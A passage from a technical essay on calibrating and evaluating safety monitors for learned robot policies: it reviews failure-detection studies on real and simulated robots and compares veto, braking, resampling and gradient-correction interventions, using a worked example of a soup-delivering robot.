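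Calibration rollouts may also depend on each other. Nineteen deliveries on one quiet afternoon contain less information than nineteen spread over a month. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that a version of the guarantee still holds under such dependence, but with error terms added to α.

Updating the policy causes a more basic problem, because a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points this out and adds an offset to the old threshold to allow for the change in scores. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data instead. In the usual form of reweighting, a run counts for more if the new policy is more likely to produce it. This can't help with behavior that the old policy never showed, because no calibration run contains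 it. If the policy keeps learning from its own data, each round also depends on the earlier ones, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that ordinary weights don't explicitly account for this.

People adapt to the robot as well. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem in which a new safety distance changes how pedestrians move, and so changes which distance is safe. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that stays correct after everyone reacts to it.

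The guard can even spoil its own calibration. Suppose developers recalibrate each month on the passes that the guard allowed, while the policy keeps proposing the same speeds. The first threshold removes the most unusual 5% of passes. The next removes 5% of what remains, and so on:

| Calibration round | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Share of proposed passes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 95% |
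| 2 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 60% |

After ten rounds the guard vetoes 40% of passes, although none of them has become more dangerous. Developers could prevent this by recalibrating on supervised runs with the guard switched off.

### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 5% means that the alarm flags 5% of safe actions, not that 95% of alarms are real. An operator who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that the action is hazardous, which also depends on how common hazards are.

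Suppose one action in 1,000 is hazardous, and the alarm flags 90% of hazardous actions and 5% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 of the 100 hazardous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real.

The alarm causes about 55 unnecessary stops for each hazard it catches, so it is worth having if a hazard does more than 55 times as much harm as a stop. That is easily true if the robot might knock someone over and a stop takes ten seconds. It may not be true if each alarm calls a person, who could well start ignoring the alarms. Raising the threshold to reduce the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make 47% of alarms real if the alarm still caught 90% of hazards, but a higher threshold usually catches fewer.

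### Converting energy to a probability with labelled hazards

To make this comparison for each action, a designer needs a probability of harm. The most common way to get one is Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to actions with known outcomes:

P(harm | E) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aE + b)))

The number a corrects the energy's scale, while b accounts for its arbitrary zero point and the base rate of hazards. If one case in a thousand is hazardous and hazards are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s, the fit for the passing robot has a = 1 and b = −8.6. An energy of 8 then means a 36% risk, as in the earlier calculation. If training had made every energy half as large, the fit would have a = 2 and give the same probabilities.

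Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as energy rises. Suppose developers sort 4,000 labelled actions from lowest to highest energy and split them into four equal groups, with 1, 5, 3 and 20 harmful actions. The third group has fewer harmful actions than the second despite its higher energy, so the method pools the two, and the estimated risks are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.4% and 2%. However, isotonic regression needs more labelled hazards than Platt scaling, which estimates only two numbers.

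Neither method can separate actions with the same energy. Standing still and passing at 1.2 m/s both have an energy of 8. If most hazardous actions are fast, a perfect fit gives both a risk of 43%, although the true risks are 0.05% and 60%. The 43% is the correct average for actions with that energy but a poor estimate for either one. A well-calibrated probability can therefore be of little use for choosing between actions.

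Labelled datasets also tend to contain a far higher share of hazards than occurs in practice. In the *WAtcher* data, the odds of hazard were about 0.41 to 1. If the real rate is one in 1,000, those odds are about 409 times too high. The designer then has to divide the predicted odds by 409, which turns a prediction of 50% into 0.24%. This correction is valid only if the recorded hazards resemble the real ones in everything but frequency.

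### Probabilities without recorded hazards

Without labelled hazards, estimating a probability requires an assumption about rare events. Jiao's traffic model, for example, relies on an assumed shape for the tail of the distribution of ordinary spacing. Suppose the passing robot comes within 40 cm of the person in 1% of recorded passes and within 20 cm in 0.1%. If each 20 cm closer reduces the share tenfold, the robot touches someone once in 10,000 passes.

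The data can't confirm the extrapolation from ordinary passes to contact. People might jump aside at the last moment, making contact rarer than estimated, or contact might have a separate cause, such as a failed sensor, that ordinary passes don't reflect. The extrapolation also works only because contact is known to occur at a distance of zero. The corresponding energy isn't known in advance, so a curve fitted to the tail of safe energies can estimate how often high energies occur, but not how often they cause harm.

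### Checking a probability when harm is rare

The basic check is to collect actions with the same predicted risk and count how many end in harm. Among 10,000 actions with a predicted risk of 0.1%, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 10, but the count will often vary between 4 and 16 by chance, so the check could miss a 50% error in either direction. Passing also doesn't show that the model can tell hazardous actions from safe ones, because a model that gave every action the average risk would pass.

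Even when no harm occurs, the data give an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk is p, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Developers therefore need about 3,000 harmless trials to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000. To show at the same confidence that a vehicle has at most one fatal crash per hundred million miles, they would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

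Reviewing the actions with the highest energy is more efficient, because most of the hazards should be there. In the example with 100,000 actions, reviewers could examine all 5,085 alarms and find the 90 real hazards. The 10 missed hazards are much harder to find among the 94,915 actions that raised no alarm. A random sample of 3,000 of these would most likely contain no hazards. Reviewers could then conclude only that probably fewer than 95 hazards were missed, so they couldn't tell the true miss rate of 10% from one of 50%.

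Vetoes make the check harder still, because nobody learns whether a blocked action would have hurt someone, and the blocked actions are the ones the guard rated riskiest. Developers can record the guard's scores without letting it intervene, either in a simulator or under close supervision. They can also predict a more common event, such as coming within 20 cm of a person. In the passing example, this happens ten times in 10,000 passes and contact only once, so checking the prediction takes about a tenth as many passes. But developers must still assume how often a close pass leads to an injury until they have recorded enough injuries to measure it.

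## Tests on robots: detectors trained only on successful runs

Robot laboratories mostly test their detectors on task failures, which are far more common than injuries. A towel-folding policy may fail in a quarter of its runs, so a few dozen runs give a first impression of how well a detector works. In the four studies below, each detector learns a score from successful runs or demonstrations and has an alarm threshold set from successful runs. The studies then count how many failures the alarm catches. None of them trains an energy-based model. In place of the energy, they use scores from normalised flow models, networks that imitate other networks, or the policy's own plans.

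### How logpZO scores an observation

Xu and colleagues built the detector FAIL-Detect for policies that imitate human demonstrations. Such a policy takes in camera images and the robot's joint positions, plans a short sequence of movements, carries out part of it and plans again. FAIL-Detect uses the policy's image encoder to condense the images. The resulting observation, O, is a list of 274 or 548 numbers in simulation and several thousand on real robots.

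Their new score, logpZO, uses flow matching, here running from observations to random noise, Z. The network f learns the directions along the way:

f(O + s(Z − O), s) ≈ Z − O, for s between 0 and 1

The detector scores a new observation by following these directions to an end point, Z_O, and taking its squared length, ‖Z_O‖². Familiar observations should end up near the centre of the noise and unfamiliar ones far from it. With the passing robot's exact flow, a speed of 0.6 m/s scores 0. A speed of 1.2 m/s is four standard deviations away, so it scores 4² = 16, twice its energy.

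Xu and colleagues also tested the full density score, lopO, which accounts for how the flow stretches space. They expected it to do worse because the stretching is hard to estimate with so many inputs, and it wasn't among the two best scores in their simulations.

In their appendix, Xu and colleagues describe a shortcut that changes what logpZO means. It replaces the whole route with one large step, Z_O = O + f(O, 0). At s = 0 the network receives only the observation, which training pairs with random noise, so its best guess for the noise is the average, zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore output −O, making Z_O zero for every familiar observation, although Xu and colleagues state that Z_O is a sample from a bell curve. Any score above zero would then be the network's error on the trivial task of outputting −O. Networks tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, so the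 score can still work as an alarm, but it isn't really a density score.

It is closer to random network distillation (RND), another score in the comparison. RND trains a network on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs. FAIL-Detect's version of RND takes both the observation and the planned actions as input.

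A third approach, STAC, uses only actions. At every step it samples 256 plans from the policy and compares them with the plans from the previous step over the period where they overlap. The score rises if the plans keep changing.

### What FAIL-Detect caught

In simulation, the robots put a square nut on a peg, dropped a can into a bin, assembled a frame and passed a hammer from one arm to the other. In half of the tests, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm during the run. For their main policy, they did 1,000 or 2,000 test runs per setting and calibrated each threshold on about 750 to 990 successful runs.

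The tests on real robots were much smaller. They used the towel and spill tasks with the changes already described, and in some runs a person also pulled the towel away after the first fold. One evaluation with the disturbed towel used 20 runs, five of which failed, so each missed failure lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. However, these figures are averages that use whichever score did best in each case. A developer without failure data couldn't know which score to pick, and any one score chosen in advance would do somewhat worse.

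logpZO was the most consistent single score. It came first in nine or ten of 16 comparisons in simulation (the paper gives both numbers), against four for STAC and two for RND, and in seven of 12 on real robots. Half of the 16 comparisons use "weighted accuracy", though, and this was where logpZO did best. The formula multiplies the share of failures caught by the policy's success rate, and the share of successes left alone by its failure rate. In the can task the policy succeeded in 98% of ordinary runs, so an alarm that sounded on every run would have a weighted accuracy of 98%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and on that measure Xu and colleagues single out RND.

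The comparison with STAC also doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the threshold. STAC adds up its score over the run and compares the total with a constant. On the nut task it raised the alarm after 352 steps on average, although a successful run took only about 151. When Xu and colleagues used FAIL-Detect's time-varying band instead, the alarm came after 119 steps and the weighted accuracy doubled from 0.38 to 0.76. With the band, STAC raised the alarm earlier in all eight settings but was less accurate in three. STAC also needed 1.45 seconds of computing time per step, compared with 0.04 for logpZO, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the tests on real robots.

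FAIL-Detect's alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended, but often not before the mistake. In the examples that Xu and colleagues show, the score jumps when the nut slips out of the gripper, when the arms drop the hammer and when the towel fold goes wrong. An alarm at that point can save time on a failed fold, but it is too late to prevent an injury if the dropped hammer hits someone.

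### Does logpZO keep its lead?

Römer and colleagues tested logpZO again in 2025, comparing it with a new detector, FIPER. Their robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks, pushed a T-shaped object into place, folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. FIPER combines RND, applied to the policy's internal summary of the observation, with a measure of the policy's uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, it samples many plans, sorts the planned positions into small cells and computes the entropy, which is low if the plans fall into a few cells and high if they scatter over many. Variance would be misleading here because it is high even when the plans form two tight groups, one on each side of an obstacle, whereas entropy stays low.

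Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 78% and logpZO 69%. logpZO's results ranged from 92% on the chair to 55% on the T-shape, which is barely better than guessing. FIPER also raised its correct alarms slightly earlier, 30% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 35% for logpZO. But the version of FIPER that produced these figures flagged 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's threshold type, and the number of recent steps it sums, based on its performance in tests that included failures, so none of the detectors in this comparison was entirely free of failure data.

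Adding up scores over recent steps mattered because successful runs often contain a brief oddity. An alarm that reacted to single steps, as logpZO does in FAIL-Detect, flagged most successful runs.

In 2026, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, moved on to policies that follow written commands and can do many tasks. Their score needs two copies of the policy, which they make by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model twice with the data in a different order. These policies generate actions by flow matching, starting from noise. At several points on the way, the detector compares the directions v₁ and v₂ in which the two copies would move the half-formed action x_s:

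disagreement = average of s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁(x_s, O) − v₂(x_s, O)‖²

The weight s/(1 − s) grows as the policy generates the action. The paper proves that for exact flows, with s averaged evenly from 0 to 1, this expression equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The expression refines the ensemble idea and measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, rather than how unusual the scene is.

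The tests included simulated kitchens with altered lighting, camera positions and furniture, and a real arm that worked among unfamiliar pieces of fruit. Disagreement had a balanced accuracy of 72%, against 64% for logpZO, the strongest of the four competing scores. Disagreement did better because it gave fewer false alarms, raising no alarm on 81% of successful runs, against 58% for logpZO. If these percentages average over the same runs as the accuracies, logpZO caught more of the failures, about 70% against 63%. An operator who cares much more about missed failures than about interruptions might still prefer logpZO. Running the second copy of the policy for disagreement also added 89 milliseconds to each decision on the real arm, making it about one and a half times as long.

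The largest gap between detectors comes from Huang and colleagues' tests on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. The real machine pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a small tube. The test set had 320 failed and 80 successful runs. Their score is again the squared length of the noise, but their flow takes the four most recent images and the next four commands and learns which image should follow. An observed image gets a high score if it doesn't fit the commands. With the camera on the robot's wrist, this score caught 95.6% of failures and logpZO caught 61.9%, both with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs.

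The table puts the three studies on the same scale. The surgical accuracies follow from the reported detection and false alarm rates.

| Test | Balanced accuracy of logpZO | Balanced accuracy of the study's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks (Römer and colleagues, 2025) | 69% | 78% |
| Policies for many tasks (Römer and colleagues, 2026) | 64% | 72% |
| Surgical tasks, wrist camera (Huang and colleagues) | 80% | 97% |
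| Surgical tasks, fixed camera (Huang and colleagues) | 72% | 73% |

So logpZO lost its lead only to the score that each study set out to promote. On average, it still did better than the other detectors that the three teams took from earlier work, including the two halves of FIPER. In the surgical tests with the wrist camera, RND caught 42% of failures and the entropy of the plans caught 29%, although entropy alone had beaten logpZO in the 2025 study. Each team also had to adapt competing methods to its own robots and image encoders, and people usually tune their own method more carefully, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of eight or nine points. The 34-point gap in detection with the wrist camera is harder to explain this way, but it disappears with the fixed camera, so the position of the camera seems to matter as much as the choice of score.

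### Observations, plans and consequences

The surgical study counts the failures of each type separately, which shows why the inputs matter. These are the detections for six of the twenty types, with the wrist camera for the scores that use images:

| Failure | Image given history and commands | logpZO (current observation) | Entropy of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the camera image, needle task | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
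| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ring drifts sideways | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Insecure grip on the needle | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Ring not lined up with the post | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Camera image freezes | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The entropy of the plans rises when the policy is uncertain what to do, for example after gripping a needle badly. It doesn't flag failures that occur while the policy is confident, and it missed all 40 failures in the tissue task. logpZO flags blood on the lens immediately, because no successful run looks like that. But when the ring drifts sideways, each individual image could come from a successful run, and only the movement is wrong. To detect that, a model needs information about the movement the robot intended. When Huang and colleagues removed the commands from their model and kept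 the history, detection fell from 95.6% to 83.4%.

A score conditioned on the past can miss a scene that is strange from the beginning, because each image follows quite normally from the one before it. Huang and colleagues started some runs with the needle in an unfamiliar position. With the fixed camera, logpZO detected 19 of the 20 failures in these runs, while the conditional score detected only three. As with the person lying on the floor, it helps to score the situation separately. Raising an alarm when either score was too high increased detection from 46% to 64% with the fixed camera, without adding false alarms.

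The method of turning a prediction into a score matters at least as much as the inputs. Huang and colleagues also used the same trained model to predict the next image and measured how far the real image was from the prediction. This distance caught only 20% of failures, with more false alarms. A single prediction can't represent several acceptable outcomes, and a plain distance treats common and rare deviations the same. The length of the noise accounts for normal variation, as the passing robot's energy does by measuring speed in standard deviations.

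The missed failures were mostly subtle. Of the 14 that the wrist-camera score missed, seven were rings not lined up with the post. Xu and colleagues report that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A failure that leaves the gripper in its usual state could then pass as normal. Some failures can't show up early in any score. In the pretzel task, Römer and colleagues twisted some of the ropes about their own axis, and a twisted rope looks ordinary until the robot lays it down and it springs back.

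Detection rates may also be lower in real use. Huang and colleagues staged 230 of their 320 failures, for instance by opening the gripper or holding the tissue in place. Their score detected 99% of these but only 88% of the 90 failures that the policy produced on its own. The counts for each failure type imply that logpZO detected 58% of those 90.

The detectors gave little advance warning. In the surgical test, the alarm came on average about one second after the failure began, counting only the failures it caught. The delay was less than half a second for a dropped needle and more than three seconds for an unfamiliar starting position.

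The small number of runs is another limit. The thresholds for the command-following policies were set using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and ten on the real arm, about as few as the surgical robot's 19. When the surgical team recalibrated its detector 500 times, each time with 19 randomly selected runs, the detection rate varied by only about two points around 95%. The false alarm rate is less certain, because two false alarms in 80 successful runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.7% and 8.7%.

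### A failed task and a harmed person

The failures these detectors learned to catch are often harmless. The pretzel task counts as a failure if the rope isn't in the right shape after 70 steps. The T-shaped object has to cover at least 90% of its target. The folded towel has to end up in the corner of the table, so dropping it counts as a failure. A run would still count as a success if the robot swung an arm past someone's face before folding the towel correctly.

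Such a dangerous success can also make the detector more tolerant, as can the near-misses in the passing robot's log. If the most dangerous calibration run sets the threshold, later runs may be just as dangerous without triggering an alarm.

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing for harm, since a dropped needle or disturbed tissue could injure a patient. But they used synthetic tissue and reported whether the run failed, not how much force the instrument applied or what it damaged.

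Suppose the passing robot makes 1,000 deliveries, five of which hurt someone. In one, it spills the soup on a person, which is also a failed delivery. In the other four, it bumps into somebody and then delivers the soup. The best surgical detector catches 95.6% of failures and flags 2.5% of successes. If a detector with the same rates scored harmful successes like any other success, it would catch an average of 0.956 + 4 × 0.025, or about 1.06, of the five harmful deliveries and miss almost four.

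This may be too pessimistic, because a run with a collision probably looks unusual and would then score higher than an ordinary success. Some of the alarms that these studies count as false may therefore have been justified. None of the four studies measured how often that happens, so their false alarm rates could overstate how often a detector interrupts needlessly, just as their detection rates could overstate how many hazards it catches.

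I think the results are decent evidence about hazards that arise when the robot loses control of what it is doing, such as a slipping needle or an arm that doesn't move as commanded. In those cases, task failure and harm tend to have the same cause. The results provide very little evidence about a robot that does its job smoothly but dangerously, as happens at the blind corner. Researchers could learn more without building new detectors if reviewers went through the recorded runs again, marked contacts with people, excessive force and near-misses, whether or not the robot finished its task, and compared those marks with the scores.

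## Blocking, replacing and correcting a single action

The detectors in those tests only raised an alarm, but a working robot also needs a rule for what to do next. Suppose the passing robot's policy proposes 1.2 m/s and the threshold is 1.92, the level that 5% of safe passes exceed. The mildest rules only block that proposal, while the strongest rewrite the action.

Five recent robot systems show how such rules work in practice. Their scores come from hand-set limits, labelled outcomes or demonstrated positions rather than from an energy trained on safe actions, so the results are more informative about the interventions than about learned energies.

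### Veto with a fallback

The rule for a veto is

execute a if E(a | s) ≤ τ, otherwise execute the fallback

where τ is the threshold. The energy at 1.2 m/s is 8, so the guard blocks the pass. This takes only one energy calculation per action and leaves every action below the threshold unchanged. The main cost is delay from false alarms, on average one unnecessary stop in a delivery with 20 safe passes.

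The obvious fallback is to stop, and the designer has to exempt it from the check. Otherwise the guard would block it, because standing still also has an energy of 8. The exemption must cover the whole braking movement, because the energy is above the threshold at speeds below 0.31 m/s.

An exempt fallback needs a separate argument for its safety. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) provides one for vehicles whose motion can be predicted exactly. The filter allows an action only if it finds a sequence of later commands that avoids all obstacles and ends at a standstill, and it stores that sequence. If it finds no such sequence for the next proposed action, it rejects the action and follows the stored sequence. A stationary vehicle can stay stationary, so the stored sequence never runs out. Park and colleagues prove that if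 the first action passes and the filter looks far enough ahead to include braking, the vehicle stays safe from then on.

The proof assumes that standing still is safe. This is reasonable among fixed obstacles, but less so in a busy corridor, where a trolley could hit the stopped robot, or when the robot is supporting a person's weight.

Park and colleagues also tested the filter at a simulated intersection, with a hand-set score based on the distance between vehicles. In 100 runs with five vehicles, the original policy caused 15 collisions and the filtered policy caused none. But the filter intervened in 38 runs, so at least 23 of them would have ended without a collision anyway.

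### Braking along the planned path

A fallback can slow the robot along the path its policy has planned, instead of stopping it completely. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a filter called PACS, which calculates every position that the robot and a nearby person could reach. The robot continues only if it could still brake before a harmful contact. Engineers set the contact limits by hand. While sorting blocks, for instance, the robot must be stationary before any contact is possible, and while feeding someone it may hit them with at most 0.001 joules, a limit chosen to protect the eye.

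PACS keeps to the path because the policy is reliable mainly in positions that its training demonstrations visited. The policy is a diffusion policy, which imitates demonstrations by turning random noise into a short sequence of actions. A sideways correction of a few centimetres can take the arm to a position that no demonstration included. The policy's next action is then less reliable and may need another correction, which can take the arm even further from the demonstrated positions.

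Slowing down avoids this, provided that a slow robot is not itself unfamiliar to the policy. For this reason the policies on the real robot received camera images and joint angles but no velocities. (The simulated policies did receive two successive positions, from which a network can infer speed, but braking caused no clear loss there either.)

The experiments compared PACS with a control barrier function, a hand-made safety function that changes each command just enough to keep the robot away from forbidden states. When a real arm sorted blocks next to a person, it completed 80% of its runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier function. In simulation, the completion rate was 69% or 72% with PACS, depending on the type of limit, 4% with the barrier function, and 70% without safety interventions. These results come from one barrier-function method, and others might do better.

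The real policies completed about as many runs with PACS (80%) as without it (79%), but without it, every run broke a safety limit. Each safety check took 0.2 milliseconds, so PACS added little delay.

If the guard uses a learned energy, leaving the path could also set off the next alarm, because an unfamiliar position raises the energy of the state. Braking avoids unfamiliar positions, but low speeds also have high energy. The designer would still need the exemption for braking, or a one-sided score like the one for traffic, which treats only fast passes as risky.

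### Asking the policy for another action

Many policies include some randomness, so when the guard rejects an action, it can draw another from the policy. It repeats this until an action has an energy of at most τ, and uses the fallback after a fixed number of failures. The policy could have proposed any accepted action by itself, and the relative frequencies of the passing actions don't change.

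Suppose the passing robot's policy proposes speeds from a bell curve with mean 1.2 m/s and standard deviation 0.15 m/s. Only 2.1% of these are slow enough for the guard to accept, so it needs 48 attempts on average. With a limit of ten attempts, it uses the fallback 81% of the time. If the policy's mean were 0.9 m/s, the guard would accept almost half of the proposals, and two attempts would usually be enough. Resampling therefore takes few attempts only when the policy is already nearly right.

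Repeated failures are informative too. As with harmless trials, 100 in a row show with 95% confidence that the chance of a passing proposal is below about 3%. Park and colleagues use a similar argument to choose how many sequences their filter should try. To conclude that at most a share ε of the sequences it might draw are safe, with a chance of error of at most β, it needs

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + 1)

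With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the number of samples, N, is 757. In the obstacle test, raising N from 379 to 7,569 reduced the number of starting positions at which the filter intervened by less than 4%, from 4,717 to 4,549. The sampling method mattered more. A simpler method that concentrated the samples around one route made the filter intervene at 5,601 positions even with the largest N.

### Choosing the lowest-energy candidate

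The guard can also draw N candidates at once and choose the one with the lowest energy. For the passing robot, the best of 10 candidates averages 0.97 m/s, which is still too fast. The best of 100 averages 0.82 m/s, which is slow enough. The chosen action still needs the threshold check, since all the candidates could be hazardous.

This rule changes the policy even when nothing is wrong. If the robot can choose between 0.6 and 0.75 m/s, the rule always picks 0.6, although 0.75 is safe and delivers the soup sooner. Over many decisions, the robot ends up doing whatever was most common in its data.

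*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching only after an alarm and then choosing the acceptable candidate closest to the original proposal. For the passing robot, that is a speed of 0.89 m/s. This step, called a projection in mathematics, changes the action as little as possible, but it leaves the action right at the threshold, where a small error in the energy could mean the action is unsafe.

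The robots plan from camera images. One model predicts how each plan would unfold, and a small network, trained on simulated runs with labelled safety violations, estimates the risk. After an alarm, the system evaluates 385 plans over three rounds, sampling near the most promising plans found so far. If none passes, the robot stops or takes the plan with the lowest estimated risk. The table compares the original policy with the guarded one in simulation. A safe arrival means reaching the goal without breaking a safety limit.

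| Task | Safe arrivals, original | Safe arrivals, guarded | Runs with violations, original | Runs with violations, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving between two rooms | 75.5% | 88.2% | 21.5% | 2.3% |
| Moving a jointed arm | 8.5% | 50.2% | 84.5% | 37.8% |
| Driving through mazes | 50.0% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 8.6% |
| Moving a cube | 97.5% | 97.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 75.6% | 75.7% | 16.5% | 15.4% |

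The guard helped a lot in the first three tasks but hardly at all in the last two. In the first two tasks, it could run only four searches per run, after which the robot followed the original policy regardless of alarms. Some of the remaining violations may have happened after it reached this limit.

Choosing the closest passing action can make a robot stall. Suppose a plan heads straight into a wall at speed v, and the robot could slide along the wall at speed w instead. The squared difference from the plan is v² + w², which is smallest when w is 0. The closest safe action is therefore to stop. At the next decision the policy probably proposes the wall again, and the robot stays where it is. Deng and colleagues add a penalty for changing speed:

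v² + w² + (w − v)² = 2(w − v/2)² + 1.5v²

The cost is smallest at w = v/2, where it is 1.5v², compared with 2v² for stopping. In the maze runs where only the final choice among candidates was changed, the penalty reduced stalls from 2.1 to 0.7 per run and raised safe arrivals from 72% to 76%. Violations also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1% of runs, and near a person a stall may well be preferable to a violation.

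Because searching takes time, the guard should slow the robot down during the search. In the mazes, the slowest 5% of decisions took about 0.2 seconds or longer, and a robot moving at 1.2 m/s covers 24 cm in 0.2 seconds.

Frequent alarms can also undo the benefit of a good risk score. In the block-pushing task, the risk network ranked hazardous plans above safe ones almost perfectly, but Deng and colleagues found no good threshold for flagging them. A high threshold flagged none of the 242 safe plans but caught only 3.5% of the hazardous ones. A lower threshold caught 96.5% and prevented violations in six runs, but it also flagged 17 safe plans. In 139 cases no candidate plan passed, and safe arrivals fell by 1.3 percentage points overall as a result of these alarms.

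### Weighting the policy by energy

Instead of choosing a single candidate, the guard can change how likely each action is:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(−λE(a | s))

Here π is the original policy and λ sets the strength of the change. With λ = 0 the policy stays the same, and with a very large λ the robot almost always takes the lowest-energy action available. The modified policy minimises the sum of λ times the average energy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. Adding the same constant to the energies of all actions in a state doesn't change the result.

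For the passing robot, the product of the two bell curves is another bell curve, with mean (1.2 + 0.6λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the mean is 0.9 m/s and 52% of the actions still exceed the threshold. With λ = 3, the mean is 0.75 m/s and about 3% exceed the threshold. Weighting makes high-energy actions rarer but doesn't exclude them, so the guard still needs a veto afterwards. The guard usually has to draw many candidates and pick among them with these weights, which takes about as long as choosing the best of N.

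In *JevVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula to improve existing robot policies without retraining them. Their score for each candidate combines the policy's preference, a learned energy and a bonus for the original proposal. The robot executes the highest-scoring candidate instead of drawing one at random. Depending on the task, they train the energy on recorded successes and failures, expert corrections or similarity to demonstrations. An action with low energy is therefore likely to succeed but may still be unsafe.

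The share of completed tasks rose by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on five simulated benchmarks. Wang and colleagues break down the result for one of them, a pick-and-place task. The method replaced the original proposal in 1,316 of 1,800 cases. This turned 82 failures into successes and 59 successes into failures, and the other 1,175 replacements didn't change the outcome. A network with random weights turned 86 failures into successes but 96 successes into failures. Training thus helped mainly by reducing the number of successes that the method turned into failures.

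Those 59 spoiled runs are a reason for a safety guard to intervene less often. Replacing actions only after an alarm would probably avoid some of them but also miss a few rescues.

### Moving the action down the energy gradient

The most intrusive rule alters the action itself, moving it step by step towards lower energy:

a ← a − η ∇ₐE(a | s)

where η is the step size. At 1.2 m/s the slope of the passing robot's energy is 2 × 0.6/0.045 = 26.7. With η = 0.01125, the first step lowers the speed by 0.3 m/s, to 0.9 m/s. The energy there is 2, still slightly above the threshold. The second step gives 0.75 m/s, with an energy of 0.5, and this speed passes. The guard therefore has to recalculate the energy after every step, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network.

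The result also depends on the step size η. With η = 0.0225, the robot reaches 0.6 m/s in a single step. With η = 0.045, it overshoots to 0, returns to 1.2 m/s on the next step, and keeps alternating between the two indefinitely.

The problem is more serious when the policy proposes to wait. Starting from 0 m/s, the same small steps give 0.3 and then 0.45 m/s, which passes, so the guard makes a waiting robot drive towards a person. A veto would only have replaced one stop with another. For gradient steps and projections, the exemption must therefore also cover the policy's own proposals to stop.

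Gradients demand more of a model than ranking does. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model can rank the actions in its data correctly without having reliable slopes between them. Suppose the learned energy of the passing robot has a ripple:

E_learned(v) = E(v) − 2 sin(2π(v − 0.6)/0.3)

The ripple is zero at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 m/s, so testing the model at these speeds gives exactly the right energies, 0, 2 and 8. But the slope at 1.2 m/s is now −15.2, so the first step raises the speed to 1.37 m/s. The learned energy there is about 14, so checking the energy again after the step would reveal the mistake.

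To get better slopes, Wang and colleagues train them directly, using denoising score matching around preferred actions. They also limit the size of each correction. In one run with a block-pushing robot, the correction at one step was only 0.109 mm. The robot finished in 41 steps with such corrections, but without them it did not finish within the 200-step limit. Over the whole test, the corrections added only four successes in 250 runs.

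On a larger benchmark of 50 tasks, gradient corrections improved performance on 18 tasks and worsened it on 8. Success at basketball rose from 28% to 70%, but success at opening a tap fell from 100% to 84%. Even limited corrections can therefore make a policy worse at a task it had already mastered.

In *Reactive Motion Generation via Phase-varying Neural Potential Functions*, Tekden, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) control the robot's whole movement by having it follow the gradient of the sum of two energies. The path energy measures how much of the path remains, and the safety energy draws the robot back if it leaves the region that the demonstrations covered. The path energy also depends on how far the task has progressed, so the robot can cross its own path, as in a figure eight, and take a different direction each time it reaches the crossing.

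The safety energy is built only from demonstrated positions, without labels. It is zero in the covered region and rises with distance outside it. Gradient steps on the bell-curve energy move every speed towards 0.6 m/s, even safe ones. A designer could give the passing robot a similar flat region by replacing E with max(0, E − 1.92). Gradient steps would then not change speeds between 0.31 and 0.89 m/s.

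Adding energies can make their slopes cancel, which leaves the robot stuck. In simulated tests that started fairly close to the demonstrated path, the robot kept progressing towards its goal, or had already reached it, in more than 99.999% of cases. Tekden and colleagues traced the rare failures to cancelling slopes. They fixed these failures by sampling a few possible movements and comparing the energy one step ahead.

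The method also helped a real robot recover from a disturbance. When someone pushed the arm backwards while it was wrapping a rope around a cylinder, the rope came loose and the robot wrapped it again. However, staying within the demonstrated region doesn't protect the robot from new obstacles. When Tekden and colleagues put cubes in the workspace, they had to track the cubes with markers and add repelling terms by hand.

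### How optimisation finds errors in the score

An error in the learned energy affects a veto only if the policy proposes the misjudged action. Errors more often affect rules that search for low-energy actions, because these rules favor any hazardous action whose energy is wrongly low.

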